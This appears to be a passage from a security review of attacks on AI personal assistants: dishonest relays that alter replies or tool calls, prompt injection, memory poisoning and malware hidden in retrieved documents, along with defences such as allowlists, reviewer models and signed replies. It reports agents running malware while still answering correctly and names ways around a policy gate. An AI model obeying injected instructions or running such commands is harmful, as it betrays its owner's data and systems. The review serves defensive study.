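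Approval prompts might stop some of a relay's tool calls, but an attacker at the gateway can falsify the prompts. Neither study tested this, and the argument is based on OpenClaw's design.

False-Green Verification applies to owners who ask their assistant to write programs or scripts. An attacker at the gateway may not need to find a change that the tests miss, because he can also alter the test results before they reach the screen. Many other requests, such as a summary of the morning's mail, have no equivalent of a test, so the 69.0% and 99.7% figures have no direct counterpart for them.

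The exact success rates for agents with other tools don't apply to an attacker at the gateway. On AgentDojo's workspace tasks, the relay had to work through the model's replies over several steps, which often went wrong. An attacker at the gateway could call the mail tool directly, without waiting for the model to reach the right step. That attacker's success rate should be higher than 39.5%, but neither group measured it.

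Luo and colleagues found that altering replies at the relay added a median delay of 5.9 seconds, and more than 23 seconds in the slowest 5% of cases. Much of the work went into making the changed text consistent with the rest. An attacker who adds a prepared tool call at the gateway can skip that work, so a compromised assistant may not feel slow to its owner.

An intruder who has only the owner's login must change how the gateway works before these results apply to him. The experiments begin after that step, so their success rates don't include the chance that he fails to make the change or that the owner discovers it.

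### Whether people notice

We found no study in which researchers altered a personal assistant's replies and then measured whether its owner noticed. Luo et al. and Fu et al. call their attacks hard to detect, but they base this on computer measurements and task results.

Luo and colleagues used a statistical test to compare large sets of genuine and altered replies, and found a difference in 54.2% of the combinations of model and task type. On average, only 27% of the distinct words used in a genuine reply or its altered version appeared in both. But an owner has only the altered version, so a large difference between the two doesn't help the owner notice the change unless the altered reply also reads strangely by itself.

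Some of the altered text was apparently unconvincing. Fu and colleagues asked a language model to rate replies from their fourth and most elaborate level on a scale from 1 to 5. At the setting used in the experiments, the replies averaged 2.0 for relevance to the task, 2.2 for naturalness and 3.8 for how well the text fitted the tool call that followed. In one example, an agent looking for the function responsible for a bug suddenly wrote that it would install some packages first. A developer reading along might have stopped it there. However, the averages come from only 12 ratings, and a model's ratings are a poor substitute for developers' judgments.

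The closest evidence from human subjects comes from programmers. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) reports an online survey and a laboratory study of coding assistants that malicious training data had led to suggest insecure code. Developers who used a poisoned tool to generate code were more likely to end up with vulnerable code, and expertise in security didn't protect them. The attack differs from a relay that alters good suggestions, because the model itself produced the insecure code. But a developer would find it hard to tell the two apart, since in both cases plausible code arrives from a tool they have reason to trust. The study is therefore good evidence that expertise may not be enough to protect users from altered replies, at least with code.

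In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found that participants with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code on a series of security-related programming tasks than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study involved no attacker and used much older assistants than today's, so the size of the effect may have changed. The finding is still a reason not to treat an owner's confidence as evidence that an assistant's replies are genuine.

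People who notice something odd don't necessarily suspect tampering. *SusBench* (2025) altered the websites participants were using by adding dark patterns, which are designs that push users towards choices they might not otherwise make. In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual and why there had been so many pop-ups and promotional offers. Four people (13.8%) said they had suspected the researchers. Others blamed the companies, including one who thought they were trying to advertise products or get people onto a mailing list.

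That explanation was sensible, because real websites often do this. Assistants often make mistakes too, so an owner who receives a strange answer, or finds a sent message they don't remember requesting, may assume that the model misunderstood them. We can't estimate from the *SusBench* result how many owners would do so, since extra pop-ups are different from a false statement about the owner's own mail. *SusBench* suggests that researchers studying assistants should ask people what they thought had caused the problem as well as whether they saw it.

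Researchers already have suitable methods for such a study. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did tasks themselves and also oversaw an agent by watching recordings of its work. The researchers avoided putting them on guard by not telling them beforehand that the study was about dark patterns. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a persuasion experiment in which people talk to a manipulative agent with or without on-screen warnings. A similar experiment could give some owners genuine replies and others altered ones, and record who complained before anyone asked. It would need the group with genuine replies because some of its members would probably report tampering too.

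## Experiments that insert instructions or false context

An attacker who cannot rewrite a reply may still be able to change what the model receives, so that the model writes the misleading reply itself. Researchers have tried this by adding a few words to a trivia question and by planting text in an assistant's long-term memory. Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced, so their success rates are out of date. The experiments are still useful for understanding how such attacks work and what traces they leave.

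### Wrong answers to trivia questions

In *Injecting Falsehoods*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker positioned between the user and the model, as a relay or browser extension could be, who could change the question but not the reply. They tested seven models, the largest of which was GPT-4o, on 1,000 questions from each of three general-knowledge collections. For each model, they kept only the questions it could already answer correctly, then asked them again with added text.

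Write *q* for the question, *g* for the model and χ for the attacker's change. Let Φ(*q*, *a*) be 1 if *a* is the correct answer to *q* and 0 if it isn't. The attack succeeds when

Φ(*q*, *g*(*q*)) = 1  and  Φ(*q*, *g*(χ(*q*))) = 0

The table gives the share of questions, averaged over the three collections, that the model answers correctly in their original form but incorrectly when altered.

| What the attacker added | All seven models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
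|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to answer wrongly | 55.3% | 41.8% | 85.3% |
| A false statement about the subject | 42.9% | 17.2% | 30.3% |
| A statement about something else | 26.3% | 17.4% | 17.7% |

The 85.3% is the study's headline result, but GPT-4o-mini was only following the instruction in the question. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that the model gave wrong answers so often because it is good at following instructions. This attack is also of limited use, because the attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer the model gives.

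An attacker can use a false statement to suggest a particular answer. But with GPT-4o, false statements did no more damage than unrelated ones, so the model seems to have been distracted rather than persuaded. Part of the 17% may also come from the scoring, which checked replies for the expected wording and could have counted a correct answer in other words as a successful attack.

Trivia questions are easier for a model because it has usually learned the answers in training. To tell whether the bank has written to the owner, it has to rely on what the mail tool returns. Choi and colleagues tested six models released in 2025 on questions that likewise depend on a tool's output, such as who wrote the first comment in a list. The models gave the attacker's answer in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when the attacker's text imitated a complete record from the tool, and in 11.8% to 20.0% when the imitation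 was incomplete.

Fastowski and colleagues also explain why an attacker might prefer to change the question even if he could change the reply. Companies often sign replies but not questions. A signature is a code that shows who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it since. If the attacker alters the question, the server signs the wrong answer as it would any other, because its own model produced it.

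The attack can change the model's uncertainty, which software can measure from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible word. With Mistral-7B on one set of questions, the instruction to answer wrongly raised average uncertainty from 0.23 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 means that one word had all the probability at each step. The false statement raised it only to 0.25, and on the other two sets uncertainty fell slightly. A classifier trained on several such measures did better than these averages suggest, but owners don't see the probabilities in a chat window. A relay that altered the question could also alter the probabilities on their way back.

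### Malware behind a correct answer

Lupinacci and colleagues tested whether an agent would install malware on the computer it ran on while giving the user the expected answer. They built simple agents that could run commands and tried them with 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted an attack as successful if the malware ran and connected back to their second machine.

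In the version closest to an ordinary owner's situation, the attacker hid an instruction to run malware in a document the agent consulted, without ever contacting the agent. An unsuspecting user then asked about something else in the document, such as a company's financial results. Fifteen of the 18 models (83.3%) ran the malware and still answered the question correctly, so the attacker had no reason to alter the reply. The command would have appeared among the agent's tool calls, but the researchers checked only the answer the user received.

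The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious instruction, ran each up to three times, and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. A model that failed once therefore counted the same as one that failed every time. This broad definition made little difference to the total, since the most effective version alone succeeded with 14 of the 18 models. However, the researchers made the attack easier by ensuring that the agent would retrieve the instruction together with the harmless text around it.

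When the attacker typed the request directly, 17 of the 18 models (94.4%) ran the malware, five of them after recognising that it was malicious. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that for these models "capability implies permission", meaning that a model treats the agent's having a tool that can do something as permission to do it.

All 18 models ran the malware when another agent passed the command on. The researchers attribute this to misplaced trust between agents, but their comparison changed the wording of the command as well as its source. The second agent received the bare command, whereas the typed and hidden versions came with pushy text meant to override the model's caution, which may instead have made it more likely to refuse. The second agent's only job was also to carry out what the first one sent, so the first agent was in effect its owner. The result is therefore a better guide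 to what happens when an attacker takes over the control interface than the results for typed and hidden commands, though only for models of that period.

Narrower tools did not always prevent the attack. The researchers gave three of the models a tool meant only for testing network connections, but it still ran the attacker's command when the model passed the command along with the address. The flaw was in the tool, which was written on the assumption that its input would contain only an address. This attack failed in the two-agent version because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest.

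### OpenClaw's tools and memory

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced the Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB), a benchmark for OpenClaw, in *From Assistant to Double Agent*. They ran OpenClaw with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini, all old or small even for February 2026. The attacker could send messages to the assistant and influence web pages or tool results, but could not change OpenClaw's code or standing instructions, or break into its computer, so PASB does not cover an attacker at the gateway.

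For the main test, the researchers chose 131 skills from OpenClaw's public registry that could do damage if misused, including 22 that sent messages, 20 that exported data and 18 that moved money. The assistant first received a harmless request that called for a different skill, and the result of that step contained an instruction to use the dangerous one. The assistant used the dangerous skill in 34.2% to 66.8% of cases, depending on the model and the instruction's wording. It called some tool in at least 95.6% of cases, so the attacks mostly changed which tool it used rather than stopping it from working.

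Simple precautions weakened the attacks but did not stop them. With Llama, the figure for the most effective attack fell from 66.8% to 33.5% when the software marked where outside text began and ended, and to 22.0% when it surrounded the prompt with protective text.

Four further tests, each with 40 cases, concerned memory. OpenClaw saves notes about its owner as files and gives them to the model again in later conversations. The attacker put his instructions in a message to the assistant, so he could have been a colleague with permission to message it.

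| What the attacker tried to do | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract part of the current conversation | 41.0% | 33.5% | 38.2% |
| Extract something from long-term memory | 62.5% | 54.0% | 59.1% |
| Change the current conversation's stored context | 57.3% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
| Change long-term memory | 71.5% | 60.4% | 66.2% |

The two tests of changing memory have a strong measure of success, because the researchers checked OpenClaw's files for the altered entry instead of relying on what the assistant said. The precision of the percentages is less convincing. Most don't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 40, so they must be averages over repeated runs, but Wang and colleagues give the number of runs only as *N*.

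### Harm after the attacker has stopped

PASB counts an attack as successful if it meets any of three conditions:

*P* = *P*<sub>leak</sub> ∨ *P*<sub>act</sub> ∨ *P*<sub>persist</sub>

The symbol ∨ means "or". The first condition is that private data appears in a reply or a tool call. The second is that the assistant takes a forbidden action, and the third is that harm occurs after the attacker has stopped supplying instructions. For example, if an attacker changed a builder's account number in the assistant's notes on Monday, and the owner asked the assistant to pay the builder on Friday, the payment would meet the third condition.

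Wang and colleagues do not report how often this third condition was met, although their framework allows for a separate figure. The 71.5% covers only the Monday part of the example. To cause harm, the assistant would also have to retrieve the altered note at the right moment and act on it, and the owner would have to miss the wrong number. The rate of lasting harm could therefore be much lower than the rate of successful changes.

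However, HiddenLayer's demonstration with a web page showed that lasting effects are possible. It is a single case with no success rate, but the model would have received the instructions added to OpenClaw's system prompts in every later conversation, without depending on a search of the assistant's memory.

### How well models resisted injection in 2026

Newer models are much harder to fool with planted instructions. Several 2026 figures come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security company Gray Swan and British and American government institutes for AI testing. According to TechFeed, it contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, using tools and operating a computer through its screen. In each scenario, an agent working for a legitimate user comes across hostile content.

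Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the Claude Opus 5 system card, the testing report Anthropic published with the model. Gray Swan has since published its own figures in a public tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report on the tracker.

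| Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% | Gray Swan |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | Gray Swan |

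Gray Swan's figures are more independent, since the company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed some of the tracker's other tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did worst here, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

OpenClaw works with many models. Judging by the results for Kimi and Nemotron, an owner who chooses a freely downloadable one to save money or keep data at home may be no better protected in 2026 than the agents in PASB were.

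Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. If an attack works with probability *p* and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack defeated an earlier model 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The attempts were evidently not independent, since some targets resisted every attempt while others failed quickly. A stranger who can send an owner a hundred emails can therefore expect a much better chance of success than with one email, but not certain success.

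The success rate also depends on the attacker. On the shared benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. In a coding test with an automated attacker that adapted to the model's responses, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 7.03%, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

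A large collection of attacks may also be variations on a few ideas. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then trained a separate version of the model to resist each tool's attacks. The tool that found 7,132 working attacks produced a weaker defence than the one that found 4,282. New attacks hijacked the first tool's version in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the second's in up to 11. The researchers blame this partly on tools that find one trick and keep rewording it. With only 40 tasks, the gap could be partly chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups.

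In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reports that its latest models already do so well on common robustness tests that the results are no longer very informative, so it trained a model to invent new attacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure.

### Orders that come from the owner's side

When an attacker logs in to the control page or changes the owner's question at a relay, the model receives the attacker's instructions as if they came from the owner. A useful assistant follows ordinary requests from its owner, such as forwarding last month's invoices. The 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 therefore can't be used to estimate how often the model would obey an intruder with the owner's login.

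A model that better resists planted instructions is no less likely to obey its user, and training that makes a model better at following its user may even help an attacker who has reached the control interface. GPT-4o-mini's result on the trivia questions suggests this, though it comes from one old model and a crude instruction.

Some tests put the attack in the user's own message. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against direct attacks and a higher one against attacks that came through tools and outside content. But direct injection usually tries to override the developer's rules, for instance to make the model reveal its standing instructions. An intruder who wants the owner's mail doesn't need to override those rules. Few models would refuse to hand over invoices, though most should refuse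 to install malware.

An attacker without a login can also mislead an assistant by planting false data instead of instructions. Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on an agent using GPT-5.2, in the simulated offices and bank accounts of AgentDojo. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 cases, while text that imitated trusted data, such as the name of an email's sender, succeeded in 49.1% of 108. The agent kept to its user's task but used the attacker's information, so its resistance to planted instructions did not come into effect. A filter designed to catch prompt injection detected none of the 108.

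One protection stopped all of these attacks by tracking where each piece of data came from and restricting what the agent could do with it. However, the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the protection. Adding unpredictable labels to the names of the data fields reduced successful attacks to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of tasks.

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 66% dealt mainly with attacks on the model's input, while 4.7% dealt with the actions an agent takes. Good figures are therefore easier to find for planted text than for any other attack route.

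### Changed input and changed output

An attacker who changes the input has less control over the reply than one who alters it directly, because the model still generates it. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, altering the reply succeeded in 89.1% of cases, and the stronger of two prompt injections succeeded in 42.6%. The practical differences between the two methods depend on where in the system the attacker has access.

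| | Text planted in an email or web page | Request changed or typed as the owner | Reply changed after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way to put text where the agent will read it | The owner's login, or a position between owner and model | A position between the model and whoever receives the reply |
| Can the model refuse? | Yes, and the best current models usually do | Only if the request looks harmful in itself | Not the altered reply, though it may object at a later step |
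| What remains | The email or page, and often a copy in the stored conversation | The typed request, or a mismatch between what the owner sent and what the provider received | A mismatch between what the provider sent and what the owner received |
| How long it lasts | Until the text drops out of the conversation, or longer through memory | The same | One reply, or longer if the software sends that reply to the model again |

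Planted text usually leaves the most evidence for an owner to find. A hostile email stays in the inbox, where an investigator can read its instructions, unless the attacker gets the assistant to delete it. Log poisoning leaves the planted text in the gateway's logs. An intruder who types into the control page also leaves his requests in the conversation, unless he has enough control of the gateway to remove them.

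A question altered at a relay leaves much less evidence on the owner's side. The gateway has stored the owner's original question and the model's answer to the altered one. Only the provider could show that the two don't belong together, and only if it has kept the request it received. The owner could ask the model the same question through a direct connection and compare the answers, but a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a different answer would be a reason to investigate further, not proof of tampering.

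The difference in how long the effects last is smaller than it appears, because a relay that changes one reply can also affect later ones. The gateway stores the altered text as the assistant's own words and includes it when it next calls the model. If the relay turned "the invoice is unpaid" into "the invoice is paid", the model might repeat the mistake in a later summary even after the owner had stopped using the relay. The relay could also tamper with a tool call to write directly to long-term memory, whereas PASB's attackers had to persuade the model to do so.

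An attacker with full control of the gateway's computer can edit the assistant's memory files directly, without persuading the model or using a tool call. The 60.4% to 71.5% in PASB would therefore not apply. Changing the password would not undo the edits, since the altered notes would stay on the disk and the model would keep receiving them as the owner's.

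## Tests of ways to detect or reject altered replies

Agents do not normally check whether a reply reached them unchanged. Liu and colleagues built a research relay that rewrites tool calls and tested it with OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. They sent 1,000 requests through each agent for every type of attack. According to Crosley, none of the four agents verified the replies. The altered calls were validly formatted in 100% of cases, or 99.6% when the relay swapped a software package for a malicious one. A permission prompt or sandbox could still have stopped these calls from running.

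An owner working alone can try to block tool calls that look harmful, but verifying that a reply is the one the model produced requires cooperation from the model provider or the relay's operator. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly against dishonest relays.

### Lists of permitted addresses and packages

An allowlist lists what an agent may use and blocks everything else. Fu and colleagues tested one that checked web addresses in commands and package names in installation commands, and let a call run only if all of them were on the list. They tried it on Claude Code with their 400 malicious calls and three bug-fixing tasks. Without such protection, the agent had run every malicious call.

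When the relay sent the malicious call alone, the allowlist blocked 419 of 1,200. The defence success rate is the share of malicious calls blocked before they run:

419 ÷ 1,200 = 34.9%

The allowlist also blocked 231 harmless calls, which makes 650 blocked calls in total. Fu and colleagues call the harmless share of these the wrong-block ratio:

231 ÷ (231 + 419) = 231 ÷ 650 = 35.5%

The 35.5% is a share of the blocked calls, not of all harmless calls, so it also depends on how common attacks are. Every run in the test contained an attack. If only one run in 100 did, and the allowlist blocked harmless calls at the same rate, then in 1,200 runs it would block about four malicious calls and 231 harmless ones, for a wrong-block ratio of 98%. An owner who got that many false alarms might well switch the allowlist off.

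Across the four levels of alteration, the allowlist blocked between 30.8% and 44.1% of malicious calls. Fu and colleagues do not explain this variation. It is odd because the check does not use the text around a call, so it should give much the same result however the relay presents the call.

A similar protection tested by Liu and colleagues, a policy gate that blocks by default, did far better. According to Crosley, it stopped all 500 commands in which the relay had substituted its own address or command, and all 500 in which it had substituted a package. It also blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless commands, and all 10 were downloads from legitimate mirror sites missing from its allowlist.

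The difference probably comes from the attacks. Liu and colleagues generated samples that changed an address or a package name, which the gate inspects. Many of Fu and colleagues' calls did something else, such as writing a faulty file, which an allowlist of addresses and packages cannot recognise. The 100% therefore measures how well the gate enforces its own rule, and the 30.8% to 44.1% is a better guide to how much harm the rule covers.

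Even against the kind of attack it was meant to stop, the gate failed when the attacker knew about it. He got past it in every sample by putting the malicious program at a permitted address or by having an innocent-looking command run a script already on the computer. Liu and colleagues still consider the gate the strongest protection an owner can set up immediately, but only as a coarse filter.

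An owner of Claude Code can build such a gate with a hook, a small program that runs before each tool call. Crosley warns that if the hook crashes or stalls, the call continues to the usual permission process instead of being refused, and it runs if the owner has turned on automatic approval. A spelling mistake in the hook's file path can also disable the gate without warning.

### Review by a second model

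Fu and colleagues also had a second model review tool calls before they ran. The reviewer received a short account of the task and the recent calls, then judged the new call in two stages. The first stage strongly favoured blocking. The second reconsidered calls that the first had flagged, but could overrule a block only with the user's explicit confirmation.

The table gives the share of malicious calls blocked at each level of alteration, with the allowlist for comparison.

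| Protection | Malicious call alone | Added to the reply | Added with matching text | Whole reply regenerated | Wrong-block ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7–43.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 21.1–25.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 9.0–14.3% |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 41.0–53.2% |
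| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 14.9–20.4% |

All four reviewers did best when the malicious call arrived alone. An attacker trying to go unnoticed would keep the model's own reply, and even the best reviewer missed nearly half of the malicious calls in such attacks. False alarms varied a good deal by reviewer. At the third level, Kimi blocked more harmless calls (582) than malicious ones (513).

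Part of the failure occurred because the models never reviewed calls that edited an existing file, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls. Even a perfect reviewer could therefore have blocked at most 87.75%. Extending the review to edits would be an obvious improvement, though it would probably cause more false alarms.

The reviewers connected directly to their providers, unlike the agents' built-in reviews, which went through the relay and blocked nothing. The two sets of reviews also differed in other ways, so the whole gap in results can't be attributed to the connection.

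This protection is less useful because it requires a direct connection. Many people use a relay because they can't reach a provider directly or find direct access too expensive. An owner who can connect directly for the reviews might do better to connect the assistant that way too. Someone who needs the relay for one particular model could still use a cheaper model, or one running at home, as the reviewer.

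### Detectors and logs

Anomaly screening scores each tool call for features that often accompany attacks, such as risky command patterns or unusually random text. Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues' version flagged 89.0% of ordinary rewritten calls, but only 50.0% of package substitutions and 50.9% of attacks that waited for a trigger. It also raised a false alarm on 6.7% of harmless calls, or about 13 a day for an agent that makes 200 calls a day. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, it caught 43.5% of ordinary rewritten calls and almost no package substitutions.

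Luo and colleagues had even less success with detectors on altered code. They tried a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. With 5% false alarms allowed, it caught 30% of the altered solutions to programming problems and 9% of the altered Django fixes. A classifier built to recognise prompt injection caught 2% of the solutions and 9% of the fixes. These detectors had little to flag because the relay's code was valid and plausible.

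They also tested CaMeL, a protection against prompt injection in which the agent acts through Python code and the software controls where data may go. On AgentDojo's simulated mailboxes and bank accounts, CaMeL cut the relay's success rate from 74.6% to 14.5%. When the researchers changed the attack so that the relay put its action inside the code that CaMeL runs, the rate rose to 50.1%. CaMeL also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 87.2% to 37.9%.

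The detectors and CaMeL have the same weakness against a relay. They check what a call contains or where its data came from, but they assume that the model wrote it. An altered call can be ordinary except for who wrote it. For example, an attacker could change which builder receives a payment without changing the form of the call.

Liu and colleagues' third protection is an append-only log, meaning that software can add entries but can't change old ones. It stores the request, the reply, details of the connection and a hash of the reply. Each entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes, so 10,000 replies would take up less than 13 megabytes. The log doesn't block altered replies, and the reply it records may be an altered one. It is useful after an incident, when the owner wants to know which conversations went through a relay later found to be dishonest. Crosley advises keeping the log where the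 relay can't reach it. If the attacker controls the gateway, the log would have to be on another computer, and even then the gateway could send it false entries.

### Signing the part that the software runs

Luo and colleagues designed sign-c to establish who wrote a tool call, whatever it contains. The provider signs the executable part of each reply, and a small program on the owner's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. DKIM uses the same principle to let a receiving mail server verify that the signed parts of a message haven't changed on the way.

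1. At installation, the local program receives the provider's public key, which it needs to check signatures, and a rule that every reply from that provider must have one. Both must come by a route the relay doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider's website or the signed installation file.
2. The agent makes a request. The local program signs it and sends it through the relay, and a component at the provider checks that signature before the model receives the request.
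3. After the model has replied, the provider's component extracts the tool calls, with their order, names and arguments, and the stated reason why the reply ended. It puts these into a standard form, computes a hash and signs the result.
4. The relay forwards the reply. It can read what it needs for routing, such as the model's name, but it doesn't have the provider's private key and so can't sign a different tool call.
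5. The local program repeats the calculation on the reply that arrived. It passes a matching reply to the agent and discards any other before a tool runs.

In Luo and colleagues' notation, the provider signs

*b* = ⟨*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*))⟩

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn, *q* the request and *c* the executable part of the reply. The function κ puts the material into standard form, and H computes its hash. If a relay adds a call that forwards a private letter, H(κ(*c*)) changes and the check fails. If it changes the owner's question, H(κ(*q*)) no longer matches. The session and turn numbers prevent it from reusing an old reply that was genuine when the provider signed it.

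The standard form is necessary because honest relays rearrange fields and change spacing. These changes don't alter the meaning of the tool calls, but they would invalidate a signature over the exact characters of the reply. Encrypting everything end to end instead would prevent the relay from reading which model the owner wants.

A dishonest relay might instead delete the signature so that the provider appears never to have sent one. This fails because, under the rule from step 1, the local program treats a missing signature as a failure. The relay can still block everything, but the owner will notice.

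In the tests, sign-c rejected all the altered replies, including 353 from the programming problems and 58 from Django. It accepted all 694 genuine AgentDojo replies and the unaltered versions of the coding replies. Signing, checking and encryption took a median of 2.97 milliseconds, while the model took 17,796 milliseconds to answer, so the reported overhead was 0.0167%. Signing the request adds about 0.16 milliseconds more.

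The absence of false rejections is less certain to hold in everyday use. Luo and colleagues used one relay program, new-api, and checked that signatures survived reordered fields and altered spacing. They did not test replies that the relay reassembles from a stream or translates between providers' formats, and such translation is a common reason for using a relay. No provider took part, and the researchers ran the signing component themselves, although a provider would do the same computation.

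The agent completed 80.9% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks with sign-c and 87.2% without it. Luo and colleagues do not explain the drop. If sign-c rejected no unaltered replies, rejections can't have caused the drop, so it may be ordinary variation in the model's behaviour between runs.

For the owner of a personal assistant, the most important gap is that sign-c doesn't sign ordinary text. A relay could delete a fraud warning or replace a phone number in an answer, and the signature would remain valid. Luo and colleagues left text unsigned because benign relays reformat it, which would cause false rejections if the signature covered it.

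### Signing the whole reply

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature that also covers the text. It adds one field to the reply, in which the provider or another issuer the owner trusts signs a statement that this reply belongs to this request. The owner's software hashes the request and the reply and compares the results with the signed values. Like sign-c, AEX uses a standard form that ignores spacing and field order, but rewording even one sentence breaks the match.

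Models usually send an answer in small pieces, and AEX links these in a chain. In simplified form, with *C*<sub>i</sub> as the piece in position *i*:

*h*<sub>0</sub> = H(request)

*h*<sub>i</sub> = H(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ H(*i*, *C*<sub>i</sub>))

Each value in the chain depends on everything before it, and the issuer signs the last one. Suppose the answer arrives in two pieces, "Your bank has written" and "about a payment you may not have made". If a relay drops the second piece, the owner receives a chain that ends too early and has no valid final signature. The issuer can also sign intermediate points so that the software can distinguish a genuine but incomplete answer from one it can't verify at all.

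AEX also lets intermediaries change messages for legitimate reasons. For example, a company's relay might remove customers' names from replies. The relay then signs a receipt linking the hash of the version it received to the hash of the version it sent on. If several intermediaries make changes, their receipts must form an unbroken chain from the provider's reply to the one the owner gets. The owner's software decides which signers to trust.

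Guan's receipt scheme suits the chains of resellers that Liu and colleagues found, but it requires care in choosing which relays to trust. Guan states that a receipt doesn't prove the change was correct or reasonable, and the owner may never see the earlier version. A trusted relay could delete a fraud warning and issue a valid receipt for the shortened reply. The owner would know who had changed the reply, which is some deterrent, but wouldn't know what had been removed.

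The owner also chooses how much of the request the signature covers. Leaving out some fields lets an honest relay add tracking information, but it also lets a dishonest one change those fields. With another setting, the signature covers only the fields the owner lists and records which of them were absent, so a relay can't add a list of tools, for example, if the owner sent none.

A valid signature doesn't prove which model wrote the answer. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models, in which 45.83% of the tested endpoints failed a check of the model's identity. By checking for the real provider's signature, users could detect a relay that answered with its own cheaper model, because the relay couldn't produce that signature, but they couldn't detect a provider that secretly switched to a cheaper model itself.

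AEX has had less testing against attacks than sign-c. Guan built a prototype and ran it in a simulated chain of gateway, relay and provider. This shows that the protocol can work, but gives no evidence about real relays or agents under attack.

### Relays that their operators cannot read

Both signature schemes need the provider's help, while AEGIS, the system described in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, needs help from the relay's operator instead. The part of the relay that handles messages runs in an enclave, an area of the computer that the hardware isolates even from the computer's administrator. The operator still manages accounts and billing but cannot access the messages.

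Before sending a request, a program on the owner's computer gets an attestation from the enclave. This is a statement, signed by the hardware, that contains a hash of the program running in the enclave. The owner's program compares this hash with that of a version whose source code someone has audited, and sends the request only if the two match. The enclave then forwards the request to one of a fixed set of provider addresses and returns the reply unchanged.

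Some agents begin to act on a tool call before the rest of the streamed reply has arrived, so a signature at the end would come too late to stop them from acting on an altered call. AEGIS instead protects each piece as it arrives, through the encrypted connection to the enclave.

The researchers tested four attacks by a dishonest operator: rewriting a command, substituting a package, waiting for a trigger before attacking, and copying passwords from the traffic. All four worked on an ordinary relay and failed on AEGIS. AEGIS has an advantage over signatures because it protects against copying, while signatures only reveal changes. Sign-c has an optional encryption layer to prevent copying, but Liu and colleagues' proposal for signed replies would leave passwords readable.

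AEGIS added about six milliseconds per request in a test with a local stand-in for the provider. Owners have to trust 851 lines of its code, few enough for a person or a coding agent to review. In a trial with ten planted faults, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten. These results are encouraging, but a dishonest operator would hide a fault more carefully than someone designing a test.

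The protection ends at the address the enclave sends the request to. If that address belongs to another reseller, the reseller can read and alter everything unless it also runs a verified enclave, which the researchers leave for future work. AEGIS also depends on sound hardware and doesn't defend against attacks that extract secrets by measuring the processor's behaviour. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages and cut off a reply, though the owner's software will recognise that the reply is incomplete.

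A dishonest operator has no reason to install AEGIS. It is most useful to honest operators who want to prove their honesty, and to owners willing to refuse any relay without that proof.

### Whether model providers sign their replies

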